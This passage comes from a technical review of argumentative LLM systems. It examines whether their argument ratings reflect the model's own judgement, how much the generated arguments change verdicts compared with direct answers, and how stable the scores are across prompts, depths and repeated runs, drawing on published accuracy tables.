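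The formula can also make models appear to agree. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, rank the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. The average agreement between two models' rankings was 0.34 when the arguments had been written independently and 0.31 when they came from a running debate. *GRASP* then asked each model only to score how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and used a formula to turn those scores into a ranking. Agreement rose to about 0.62 for both kinds of debate.

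In a debate about police searches, for instance, one argument for requiring warrants came anywhere from 5th to 20th in the models' own rankings. With the formula, it came first for five models and second for the sixth.

This is useful for anyone who wants a result that doesn't depend on the choice of model, but it is evidence against the ratings being faithful to the model. If the models' own rankings differ widely and the formula's rankings are nearly the same, the formula can't be reproducing each model's overall judgment of the debate. Misra and colleagues say the formula measures how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, and they don't claim that it reproduces the models' judgments. They found that its scores had little connection with how convincing people found the arguments.

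### Ratings taken from word probabilities

A model's ratings might be more faithful if they came from its internal calculations instead of a number it writes. Alfano and colleagues tried a version of this with Qwen2.5 7B on ten short debates. They asked the model to rate each argument's strength. They then raised the rating if the argument's wording, given the text before it, was more predictable to the model than average for that debate, and lowered it if it was less predictable.

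In a debate about a carbon tax, the model's seven ratings were all 0.8 or 0.9. After the adjustment, they ranged from 0.40 to 1. Across the ten debates, the average hardly changed (0.76 before, 0.74 after), but the standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.25. Alfano and colleagues consider the wider spread more meaningful.

It does show how little the written ratings distinguish between arguments. But the method rescales predictability within each debate so that the least predictable argument gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1, which makes a wider spread almost inevitable. Predictable wording is also a doubtful sign of strength, since a cliché is easier to predict than an original objection. Kumaran and colleagues found that fluency explains little of a model's stated confidence. An internal quantity is a better guide to the model's judgement only if the model uses it to make that judgement.

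### Removing arguments from the graph

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of cause and effect for a system closer to a full ArgLLM. Several copies of a language model act as experts, propose answers and argue about them. Another copy rates the arguments, and a gradual semantics such as DF-QuAD scores each answer. To show which arguments mattered, the system removes the link between an argument and its parent, recalculates the score and reports the change.

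The depth-2 Kepler tree from earlier illustrates the method. With a neutral start, the claim that Spain banned Kepler's works scored 0.46, which counts as false. Removing the link from the argument about Kepler's planetary tables raises the supporting argument's strength from 0.68 to 0.94. The claim then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.76) = 0.59, which counts as true. The argument about the tables is therefore decisive, although it is two steps away from the claim. In a large tree, such a calculation would help a reader much more than the list of ratings.

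Jin and colleagues call this a verifiable causal attribution, which is accurate only for the formula. ARGORA removes a link from the graph and repeats the arithmetic with every rating unchanged, whereas Freedman and Toni removed an attribute from the prompt and ran the language model again. ARGORA's result therefore can't show why the model rated the argument about the tables 0.8, or whether the model would have changed its own verdict without that argument.

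The system answers questions reasonably well. With GPT-4o mini and three experts, it scored 88.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 82.6% for the best baseline. On medical exam questions it scored 81.6%, slightly below the 82.2% for a majority vote. On six of seven datasets, when the experts disagreed, the formula replaced a wrong answer with a right one more often than the reverse.

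One feature of ARGORA makes its explanation less faithful. The system also asks a language model to judge the answers from a summary of the discussion, without the graph or its scores. If this judge prefers another answer and is confident enough, the system looks for a single link whose removal would make the formula give the judge's answer. It can remove the link without finding a flaw in the argument. The system records the change in its final report, but the edited graph is then partly a justification for a verdict reached without the graph. In these tests, the feature changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point under DF-QuAD, so it offers little benefit.

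### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares the ratings in a full ArgLLM with what happens inside the language model. *Latent Debate* (2025) comes closest by treating the model's internal states as hidden arguments for or against a claim. There is one hidden argument for each token of the claim at each layer except the last, so a 10-token claim in a 32-layer model has 310. These hidden arguments are lists of numbers, and even if they add up to the model's answer, they may not correspond to the arguments it writes.

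A direct test would need a known answer to compare the ratings with, and Plunkett and colleagues' method could provide one. Researchers could train a model, using only example verdicts, to give far more weight to archival documents than to expert opinion, then have it write and rate arguments about new claims. If the ratings reflect what drives the model's verdicts, arguments from documents should score higher. If the model relies on documents for its verdicts but rates both kinds of argument the same, the ratings don't reflect an influence that the researchers know is there. The test would also have to check whether the model mentions the documents at all, since an argument it never writes can't be rated.

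Finding a signal inside a model that predicts its rating does not show that the model uses that signal. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of 64 open-weight models that evaluate other models' answers, establishes that information about the better answer can be recovered from a model's internal activity and that some internal component influences the verdict. It leaves open whether the model uses the recovered information to reach that verdict. In some cases a model's verdict was wrong even though its internal activity contained the information it needed to agree with people.

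The timing of the measurement also matters. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical reports of affective states, such as moods, with internal signals of those states. The reports mostly tracked the signals measured after the question, not before it, because asking the question had changed the signals. The same could happen when an ArgLLM asks for a rating, so researchers would have to measure the model's internal assessment of an argument both before and after the request.

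Researchers could then use Kumaran and colleagues' technique of copying internal activity from one case to another to test whether the rating and the model's direct verdict on the claim have a common cause. They would copy the activity from a prompt in which the model rates an argument as weak into one in which it rates a similar argument as strong, then check whether this lowers the rating and whether it changes the verdict. If both change, and copying between two strong cases changes neither, the rating and the verdict probably draw on the same assessment. If only the rating changes, the model scores arguments on a different basis from the one it uses to judge whether the claim is true.

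## Whether the arguments change the verdict

An ArgLLM may classify a claim correctly because it generated good arguments, or because the language model would have classified it correctly without them. To tell which, we can compare the full system's answers with those the same model gives when asked directly. Several teams have published enough figures for this comparison, and in most cases the arguments add little.

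### The claims and the direct questions

Many of these comparisons use three sets of claims that Freedman and colleagues built from existing tests. TruthfulClaim comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. StrategyClaim comes from StrategyQA, whose questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, take several steps to answer. MedClaim comes from medical board exams, and each of its claims includes background about a patient. The researchers had language models rewrite the questions and answers as statements, then checked and corrected the statements by hand. In the main experiments, each set contains 250 true and 250 false claims, so guessing gets about half right.

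Freedman and colleagues compare ArgLLMs with three baselines. The first asks the model whether the claim is true or false, the second asks for its confidence in the claim from 0 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as true, and the third uses chain-of-thought prompting. The confidence baseline is the most useful here because an ArgLLM with an estimated starting score is roughly that baseline plus arguments, so the difference in accuracy shows what the arguments contribute.

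### Adding arguments to the model's own estimate

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini on all three sets and of the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim. The last column is an average over the three sets for seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini.

| Method | GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | GPT-4o, MedClaim | Seven models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
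| Direct question | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.664 |
| Confidence in the claim | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.657 |
| Chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.681 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.604 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.616 |
| ArgLLM, estimated start, depth 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.660 |
| ArgLLM, estimated start, depth 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.654 |

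On average, adding arguments to the model's confidence raised accuracy by 0.3 points at depth 1 and lowered it by 0.3 points at depth 2. GPT-4o gained one point at depth 1 and lost two at depth 2. With 500 claims, accuracy can easily shift by two points by chance, so these figures are no evidence that the arguments made the verdicts more accurate.

With a neutral start, the verdict depends entirely on the arguments and their ratings. Average accuracy is 60% to 62%, which is better than guessing, so the arguments and ratings carry some information about whether a claim is true, but less than the model's direct answer does. GPT-4o got 85% of the medical claims right when asked directly and 74% to 76% through its arguments, or 45 to 55 fewer of the 500 claims.

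Part of the reason may be that, when a claim starts at a neutral score, the model's knowledge affects the result only through the difference between its ratings of the two arguments. The wrong options in a medical exam are meant to look plausible, so a false claim can have a good supporting argument. If the model rates that argument 0.80 and the opposing one 0.75, the claim ends at 0.525 and counts as true, even if the model would have rejected it when asked directly. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that more elaborate confidence measures don't fix this. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models are limited at writing and rating arguments without special training, and they tried such training in 2026.

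They also conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought prompting. That is fair with an estimated start, where ArgLLMs average two to three points lower. With a neutral start, ArgLLMs average seven or eight points lower at depth 1 and more than six points lower at depth 2.

Arguments did slightly better in the pilot experiment that Freedman and colleagues used to choose their prompts. Adding arguments to the estimated start changed average accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.5 points, depending on the prompts, and they kept the prompt combination with the largest gain. On the main TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim sets, the two models from the pilot, Mistral and Mixtral, still gained about 1.8 points. Over the other 17 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by about 0.4 points. The prompts may just suit the two models used to choose them.

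Accuracy can stay the same even when the arguments change many verdicts. Suppose a model's own estimate is right for 330 of 500 claims, and its arguments then reverse 60 verdicts, correcting 30 and making 30 wrong. Accuracy stays at 66%, but 12% of the claims have a different verdict. Averages like those in the table can't distinguish this case from one in which the arguments reverse nothing. The difference matters to anyone who reads the tree for a single claim, because in the first case the arguments decided some of the verdicts, though no more accurately than the model would have on its own.

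### A better evaluator also knows more answers

The starting score makes a much larger difference in MArgE, where three small models write the arguments and GPT-4o mini rates them. When Ng and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rate the claim, accuracy rose by 13.31 points on average. The prompt for that rating tells the model to think step by step about whether the claim is true and to finish with a label from "true" to "false". This is very close to asking for a chain-of-thought verdict, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o mini on its own:

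| Method (2025) | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three small models alone | 0.710 | 0.652 | 0.602 |
| MArgE, neutral start, depth 1 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| MArgE, estimated start, depth 2 | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.733 |

The full system scores 3.5 points higher than GPT-4o mini alone on TruthfulClaim and 1.0 higher on StrategyClaim, but 2.7 lower on MedClaim, for an average gain of 0.6 points. The arguments may not account for even this gain, because the baselines don't include the claim's label by itself, and the prompt for that label differs from those for the direct answers. Ng and colleagues suggest that the system does worse on MedClaim because the small models know little medicine. If so, their arguments sometimes changed a correct verdict from GPT-4o mini to a wrong one.

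With a neutral start, the system loses much of the evaluator's knowledge. GPT-4o mini, which rated every argument in those runs, answered 76% of the medical claims correctly by itself, but the system got only 58% right, slightly fewer than the best of the small models.

*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran ArgLLMs on the same three sets of claims with a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Across the sets, the model averaged 79.5% when asked directly and 80.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, but only 68.2% as an ArgLLM. In the paper's printed example, a claim whose two arguments have equal ratings ends at exactly 0.5, which suggests that the paper used a neutral starting score.

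Their own method, ART, averaged 74.7% with the same model. It adds a tournament in which a judge model compares one supporting argument with one attacking argument and picks the more persuasive. ART turns the wins into strengths using a statistical method like those that rank players from match results, then averages these strengths with the original ratings. In the printed example, the tournament raises the supporting argument to 0.7 and lowers the attacking one to 0.4, so ART correctly judges the claim true instead of false.

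Ties may be a weakness of the plain method. If an ArgLLM counts every tied claim as false and half of those claims are true, it gets half of them wrong. But the tournament may also help because it can let the judge's direct opinion of the claim influence the score again. When there is one argument on each side, asking the judge which is more persuasive is close to asking whether the claim is true.

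Wadhwa and colleagues also had four weaker models write the arguments and Llama 3.3 70B rate them. The average accuracy of an ArgLLM rose to 63.9%, from 57.3% when each model rated its own arguments. This was higher than the 59.2% that the weaker models scored when asked directly, and ART did better still, at 67.6%. But every combination scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B did when it answered the same claims directly, which is an option for anyone already using it to rate arguments.

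If the arguments were responsible for the accuracy, we might expect a second layer of them to help. In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, a second layer raised average accuracy by about one point with a neutral start and lowered it by half a point with an estimated one. Ng and colleagues found the reverse, a loss of 1.2 points with a neutral start and a gain of 0.9 with an estimated one. In ART, the second layer lowered average accuracy from 69.0% to 56.3% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

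### When the model is unsure

Most of these tests put arguments at a disadvantage, because a model that writes them from memory draws on the same knowledge it uses to answer directly. Arguments might help more when the model is unsure of its answer, when several models contribute, or when the arguments include information from outside the model.

The best evidence about uncertainty comes from Han and colleagues, who in November 2026 tested 2,186 claims about the outcomes of debates. The claims came from six datasets, including US Supreme Court cases, Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, and online posts whose authors might change their minds. A typical claim is that the petitioner wins a Supreme Court case. The researchers removed explicit announcements of the result, so the model had to judge from what people said.

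The main version of their method, Qnt-Arg, gets the starting score from Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns scores for fixed answers instead of text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes and rates the arguments.

| Method (2026) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct answer | 74.38% |
| Chain of thought | 75.62% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 76.44% |
| Perplexity Decider, direct answer | 76.99% |
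| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 1 | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 2 | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral start, depth 2 | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg, start from DeepSeek, depth 2 | 75.30% |
| Qnt-Arg, start from Perplexity Decider, depth 2 | 78.41% |

The original kind of ArgLLM does about nine points worse than a direct answer, while Qnt-Arg does better than every baseline. Much of Qnt-Arg's lead over DeepSeek's direct answer comes from a better starting score. Qnt-Arg improves on the model that supplied its starting score by 0.9 points when that model is DeepSeek and by 1.4 when it is Perplexity Decider. Averaging the two models' direct scores gave lower accuracy than Qnt-Arg, so this small gain doesn't come only from consulting two models.

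Han and colleagues also sorted the claims by Perplexity Decider's initial confidence. Where it was at least 0.8 confident that a claim was true or that it was false, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Accuracy on these claims fell by 0.63 points, which implies that the group contained about 1,270 claims, so the arguments reversed fewer than 5% of the confident verdicts.

Qnt-Arg more than made up for this on the less confident claims. Over all 2,186 claims, it got 31 more right than Perplexity Decider. Since it got eight fewer right in the confident group, it must have gained 39 among the other 900 or so, an improvement of about four points. Arguments helped where the starting score was close to 0.5 and a small lead on one side was enough to reverse the verdict.

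A system could use this pattern by keeping the direct verdict whenever the model is confident. On these debates, that would have raised accuracy from 78.4% to 78.8%, although choosing the cut-off after seeing the results inflates the gain. The system would also give no reasons for more than half of its verdicts. And the approach depends on the model being unsure when its direct verdict is wrong, but a model may be confidently wrong about a common misconception.

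The arguments improved the verdicts only when a fixed formula limited how far they could move the starting score. When DeepSeek weighed the same graph itself, its accuracy was 75.07%, below even the 76.99% it would have scored by following the starting score in its prompt. When it received only the text of the arguments, it scored 73.92%, slightly below its accuracy when answering directly.

### When several models contribute

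Ng and colleagues' results provide some support for combining models. They compared MArgE, which pools three models' arguments in one tree, with a simpler system that builds a separate tree for each model and takes a majority vote. Both used the same kinds of prompts and the same evaluator. With each system at its better tree depth, MArgE was more accurate on all three sets of claims and with both kinds of starting score. With estimated starting scores, its lead was 1.4 points on TruthfulClaim, 1.9 on StrategyClaim and 5.1 on MedClaim. Pooling lets one model's good argument outweigh two poor ones from the others, whereas a majority vote counts each model's verdict equally, however weakly supported it is.

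Pooling also did well compared with a debate between two of the small models, judged from the transcript by GPT-4o mini. The debate method's accuracy depended heavily on which model played which role, ranging from 59.4% to 84.2% with Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim. MArgE scored about 82% with the same two models at either depth. GPT-4o mini alone scored 80.2%, so the worse assignment of roles made it much less accurate, presumably because the more persuasive debater was arguing for the wrong side. MArgE's starting score and formula make it harder for one persuasive argument to have this effect.

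Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, combined ArgLLMs to predict future events. Judgmental forecasting relies on people's judgement where there isn't enough data for a statistical model. They took questions from two public forecasting sites, GJOpen and Metaculus, and turned each into a claim, such as that an event will happen by a certain date. When different models produce similar arguments that play the same role in the tree, the system merges the arguments and gives the result the average or the highest of their ratings.

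Pairing models gave mixed results. On GJOpen at depth 1 with an estimated start, Llama 3 alone was right 75% of the time and Gemma 57%, while the pair reached 76% with average ratings and 78% with the highest ratings. At depth 2 with a neutral start, Llama 3 scored 63% and Mixtral 56%, but the pair scored only 43% with average ratings. Adding a third model often helped, particularly on GJOpen, though the trio didn't always beat its best member. Gorur and colleagues suggest that combining models works when their arguments complement each other, and that a second model adds little to one that already does well.

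### When the arguments bring in new information

The debate experiments allow a fairly clean test of whether the source of the arguments matters. Han and colleagues ran a version of Qnt-Arg with a neutral start and a single rating for each argument, which makes it much more like the original ArgLLM. At depth 2, this version scored 72.37% and the ArgLLM scored 64.64%. The main remaining difference is that Qnt-Arg bases its arguments on what the speakers said, although it also produces more arguments when there are several speakers. Arguments that stay close to the debate seem more useful for predicting its outcome than arguments the model makes up about the claim.

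ArgRAG takes its arguments from retrieved documents. Zhu and colleagues tested it in 2025 on two sets of claims. PubHealth contains claims about public health, which they tested with passages from Wikipedia. RAGuard contains claims by US presidential candidates, with passages from Reddit that are often misleading. Ordinary retrieval puts the passages into the prompt, and the model gives a verdict. The figures below are for ten passages per claim, except where the model got none.

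| Dataset and method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth, no passages | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| PubHealth, ordinary retrieval | 0.735 | 0.722 | 0.670 |
| PubHealth, ArgRAG | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.898 |
| RAGuard, no passages | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.725 |
| RAGuard, ordinary retrieval | 0.697 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| RAGuard, ArgRAG | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.804 |

The passages made the models' direct verdicts worse, but ArgRAG used the same kind of material and improved on the no-passage results by 1.2 to 7.9 points. It starts the claim and every passage at 0.5, so it didn't need an estimated starting score. Recording which passages supported or contradicted one another also helped, especially on RAGuard, where the sources conflict most.

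Some of this accuracy may still come from direct answers. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG prompts it for a verdict without any documents, and the published figures combine these verdicts with the argument-based ones. Any bias the model already has toward a verdict could also affect which passages it labels as support.

ArgRAG's advantage over ordinary retrieval didn't hold in newer tests. Han and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three other fact-checking datasets, with five and with ten passages. In all six settings, it was 3.4 to 15.7 points less accurate than ordinary retrieval, and also less accurate than DeepSeek without any passages. Because the datasets differ, we can't attribute this to the model alone. But ordinary retrieval, which had reduced accuracy in every setting of the 2025 test, improved it in three of these six. ArgRAG may have helped earlier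 models because they handled conflicting documents worse than newer models do.

Han and colleagues' own method for documents, Qlt-Arg, uses arguments to sort the evidence and leaves the verdict to the language model, DeepSeek. The decision model Jev scores the credibility of each passage. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. A rule from Dung's theory then accepts every passage that nothing attacks, and any passage whose attackers are all attacked by accepted ones. DeepSeek answers after receiving all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted ones.

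One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article under it explained that vomiting had torn the oesophagus. Given only the passages, DeepSeek answered "Yes". Jev gave the article's text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. With this information, DeepSeek correctly answered "No".

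Such conflicts arose in a minority of cases. With ten passages, the rule accepted all of them in 93.5% of cases on DeepFact-Bench, and in 73% even on CONFACT, a dataset built around conflicting web pages. Han and colleagues therefore tried using Qlt-Arg only when the rule rejected a passage, and ordinary retrieval otherwise. This version beat ordinary retrieval in all six settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. On CONFACT, Qlt-Arg did best when DeepSeek got both the credibility scores and the list of accepted passages, scoring 80.3%, compared with 76.7% with only the list and 78.2% with neither.

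ArgCheck, which Chen and colleagues presented at EMNLP 2026, works similarly. Han and colleagues describe it as collecting evidence, prioritising some sources over others, and passing the accepted evidence to a language model for judgement. They don't include it in their comparison, so their figures don't show which of the two systems is more accurate. Both lose the main attraction of an ArgLLM, because the arguments no longer determine the verdict and the explanation is no longer faithful to the calculation.

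Forecasting is a natural test of whether outside information helps, because a model can't already know the outcome. Gorur and colleagues chose six models whose training data ended before the events they were asked about, and gave them summaries of news articles to use in their arguments. On Metaculus, at depth 1 with a neutral start, average accuracy rose from 72.2% without news to 78.5% with New York Times articles and 77.8% with Guardian articles. On GJOpen, it fell slightly, from 72.7% without news to 70.5% with the New York Times and 71.2% with the Guardian.

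The system behind these figures could retrieve any article published before a question closed, and by then the news may have made the outcome fairly obvious. The researchers didn't balance either dataset between events that happened and events that didn't, so a system that leans towards "no" could score well without forecasting anything. They also compared ArgLLMs with and without news, but not with the models' direct forecasts.

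The forecasts help explain why an estimated starting score is so valuable elsewhere. Without news, it brought no advantage. Averaged over the six models, both sites and both depths, accuracy was 70.1% with a neutral start of 0.5 and 69.7% with an estimated one. On TruthfulClaim or MedClaim, the model's estimate often contains the answer because the model learned it in training, but it could not have learned the outcome of a future event.

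## Whether the scores are stable

An ArgLLM may give a claim 0.575 on one run and 0.46 on the next. The variation comes from the language model, not from DF-QuAD, which always returns the same score for the same tree and ratings. Freedman and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words. If someone repeats a request, the model may write a different argument, give a different rating, or return "N/A" where it previously wrote an argument.

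The system's builders can also change its scores by rewording the prompts, adding a layer to the tree or switching the evaluator model. Averaging scores over several runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct for a prompt that pushes ratings in one direction. Zhou and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 so that others could reproduce their results, but another seed might have produced different arguments and scores.

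### How small a change reverses a label

When a claim starts with a neutral score, a small change in one rating can reverse its label. If its supporting argument is rated 0.80 and its attacking argument 0.75, the claim scores 0.525 and counts as true. If the attacking argument is rated 0.81 instead, the claim scores 0.495 and counts as false.

A confident starting score makes the label much harder to change, but this stability isn't necessarily good, because it means the arguments barely affect the label. The starting score also comes from the model and may change from run to run.

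In their 2026 work on trained ratings, Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 reword arguments without changing their meaning, then had Qwen3-8B rate the different versions. Ratings of equivalent versions had an average variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11.

In the Kepler example, suppose the ratings of 0.85 and 0.70 each vary independently by that amount, roughly in a bell curve. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the attacking argument gets the higher rating about one time in six, which would reverse the verdict with a neutral start. Training with a penalty for inconsistent ratings cut the variance to as little as 0.005, which would reduce reversals to about one time in fifteen.

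### When the ratings are equal

Systems differ on whether a tied claim, with a score of exactly 0.5, counts as true or false. How often ties happen depends on how many different ratings the model uses. A percentage scale has 101 whole numbers, but a model that gives mostly round ones will use only a few. In the carbon-tax debate mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5 7B rated all seven arguments either 0.8 or 0.9. If a model picked between two such values at random, half of all pairs would tie. With seven labels, one pair in seven would tie if all were used equally often, and more if some were used more than others.

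The convention for ties can change many labels without changing accuracy. Suppose 100 of 500 claims tie, and half of those are true. Labelling all the ties true or all of them false gets 50 right either way, so accuracy stays the same, but switching from one convention to the other changes all 100 labels. The main ArgLLM papers don't report how many claims tie, so we can't tell how much their different conventions affect comparisons between them.

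The 2026 system with trained ratings uses an "Uncertain" band to avoid this problem. The band runs from 1/3 to 2/3 in the main tests, so with a neutral start, one side must lead by at least a third to produce a firm verdict. The band's width is another choice. When Freedman and colleagues narrowed it to 0.4–0.6 and retrained the model that writes the arguments, the change in accuracy ranged from −4.3 to +1.7 points, depending on the rating model and the dataset.

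### Nine pairs of prompts

Freedman and colleagues' 2024 pilot experiment shows how much prompt wording can matter. The table gives Mixtral's accuracy with each of the nine pairs of prompts, on 200 claims from TruthfulClaim at depth 1. The first figure in each cell is for a neutral start and the second is for an estimated one.

| Prompt for arguments | Rating prompt: certainty score | Rating prompt: quality score | Rating prompt: analyst (chosen) |
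|---|---|---|---|
| Written with ChatGPT | 0.560 / 0.690 | 0.710 / 0.730 | 0.685 / 0.765 |
| Single short argument (chosen) | 0.665 / 0.700 | 0.685 / 0.730 | 0.690 / 0.795 |
| Professional debater | 0.680 / 0.695 | 0.770 / 0.720 | 0.680 / 0.760 |

With a neutral start, accuracy across the nine pairs ranges from 0.560 to 0.770, a difference of 21 points, or 42 of the 200 claims. Chance probably explains some of this gap, perhaps half, but not all of it. An accuracy of about 0.68 on 200 claims has a standard error of 3.3 points. If nine equally good pairs were each tested on a separate sample, the best and worst would typically be about 10 points apart, and more than 15 points apart less than 5% of the time. Here all nine pairs were tested on the same claims, which should make the gap due to chance smaller, because a claim that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under another.

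Most of the evidence for a real effect comes from the two extreme pairs. The other seven are between 0.665 and 0.710, a range no wider than chance would produce. The two extreme pairs were also the lowest and highest at depth 2, at 0.615 and 0.775.

However, the winning prompt pair didn't come first in other settings. At depth 1 with a neutral start, Mixtral did best on StrategyClaim with a different pair, and Mistral did best on both datasets with a third. The pair that Freedman and colleagues chose had the highest average accuracy with an estimated start but ranked fourth with a neutral one. Someone who switches to a new model can't assume that the old prompts will still work well.

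With an estimated start, the range is half as wide, from 0.690 to 0.795. Most of this spread depends on the rating prompt. Accuracy is about 0.70 with the certainty prompt, whichever prompt produced the arguments, 0.72 to 0.73 with the quality prompt, and 0.76 to 0.80 with the analyst prompt. The claim's starting score alone gives accuracies of 0.695, 0.725 and 0.745 with these three prompts, respectively. So the arguments have less influence on the result, and the wording of the request for a starting score has more. The narrower range doesn't show that the arguments are more stable.

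### Steady accuracy and unsteady labels

Ng and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on repeated runs. They ran eight versions of MArgE three times on each of three datasets. The largest standard deviation in accuracy was 0.019, and most were around 0.01. They conclude that MArgE is stable enough for settings that require reproducibility.

That conclusion doesn't follow for individual claims, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average over 500 claims. Two runs that are each 70% accurate can disagree on up to 60% of the claims if they get different ones wrong.

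The published figures allow a rough estimate of the actual disagreement. If each claim's label varies independently of the others, the expected share of claims on which two runs disagree is

2 × number of claims × variance of the accuracy

Across all 24 combinations of version and dataset, Ng and colleagues' standard deviations give an average variance of about 0.00014. The expected disagreement is then 2 × 500 × 0.00014 = 0.14, so about one claim in seven would get a different label in a second run. Three runs per combination are too few for a precise figure, but accuracy can clearly stay almost the same between runs while many labels change.

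Accuracy has also changed little between papers. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 tests, Gemma 2 9B's results changed as little as GPT-4o mini's, with accuracy within 0.03 of the 2024 figure in all twelve settings. But this again compares averages, and Zhou and colleagues ran each setting only once.

### How repeatable model ratings are

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) compared repeated judgements item by item, though not for ArgLLMs. In *Rating Roulette*, they had three open models judge the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. One task was to label machine-written summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article. They measured each model's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

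| Model | Agreement with itself | Accuracy of a single run (standard deviation) | Accuracy of majority vote over three runs | Accuracy without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% (2.1) | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% (0.5) | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% (0.3) | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a model uses both labels equally often, an agreement of 0.33 means two runs differ on about a third of the summaries. At 0.63, they differ on nearly a fifth, yet the DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by only about half a point. The MArgE figures suggest the same pattern, but here the researchers observed it directly.

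Repeatability also depended on what the models were judging. When they compared two chatbot conversations, agreement fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, and Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. When they rated summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent on coherence and very inconsistent on fluency. An ArgLLM's rating prompt asks about relevance and accuracy together, so the model could be much more consistent on one than the other without anyone noticing.

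Turning off random sampling makes a model repeat its answer, but accuracy was slightly lower than in an average single run and 1.4 to 3.0 points lower than with a majority vote. Similarly to voting, an ArgLLM could generate each rating several times and use the average in the formula. This would require more requests and reduce random variation in the ratings, but it wouldn't remove the effects of how the argument or prompt is worded.

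*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses a scale closer to an ArgLLM's. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each score a response from 0 to 100 three times. The researchers count how often all three scores are identical, and separately compare the scores with human ratings. The separate check matters because repeatable scores can still fail to measure what they should, as they did in Freedman and Toni's study.

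Repetition also can't expose a constant bias, such as a preference for the model's own text. Zhou and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025) for the concern that models are overconfident and biased when they evaluate their own answers. In the original ArgLLM, one model writes and rates both sides, so a uniform bias would largely cancel out. For example, adding 0.1 to both Kepler ratings leaves the gap between them at 0.15 and the score unchanged. The bias would matter more if several models wrote arguments and one of them also rated them all, since its own arguments would have an advantage. MArgE avoids this because GPT-4o mini, which rates the arguments, writes none of them.

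### Changing the depth or the evaluator

Adding a second layer of arguments has had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. Ng and colleagues suggest that deeper trees can pass on useful information when the claim has a good starting score, and can introduce instability when the starting score is fixed. But in their tests, accuracy changed by an average of −1.22 points with a neutral starting score and +0.90 with an estimated one, and these changes are about as large as the usual variation between runs.

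Han and colleagues' 2026 results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash are just as mixed. Depending on the debate dataset, adding a second layer to the original ArgLLM raised its accuracy by as much as 2.1 points or lowered it by as much as 4.8. The 4.8-point loss came from a small set of Oxford-style debates and amounted to only five claims.

Depth can matter for a particular claim even when its average effect is small. The second layer lowered the Kepler claim's score from 0.575 to 0.46. It also raises the number of requests for arguments and ratings from four to twelve, which gives the model more opportunities to answer differently. The formula dampens some of this variation. When the claim starts from a neutral score, changing a second-layer rating by 0.1 moves the claim's score by at most 0.05, and usually by less.

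The choice of evaluator can matter more. Freedman and colleagues' best trained rating model rated the same arguments as the untrained one, but raised accuracy on 750 claims from 58.5% to 67.7%. The ratings alone must therefore have changed at least 69 labels, and probably more, since some correct labels will have become wrong. Han and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used Perplexity Decider instead of DeepSeek to rate the arguments and links, with the same source of starting scores. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.5%, a net loss of about 41 claims out of 2,186.

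### The spread of a single score

A person who reads one tree needs to know how much its score would vary if the model generated the tree again, and the main ArgLLM papers don't report this. Researchers could measure it by generating many trees for each claim and recording the spread of the scores. Twenty depth-1 trees for each of 500 claims would take 40,000 short requests.

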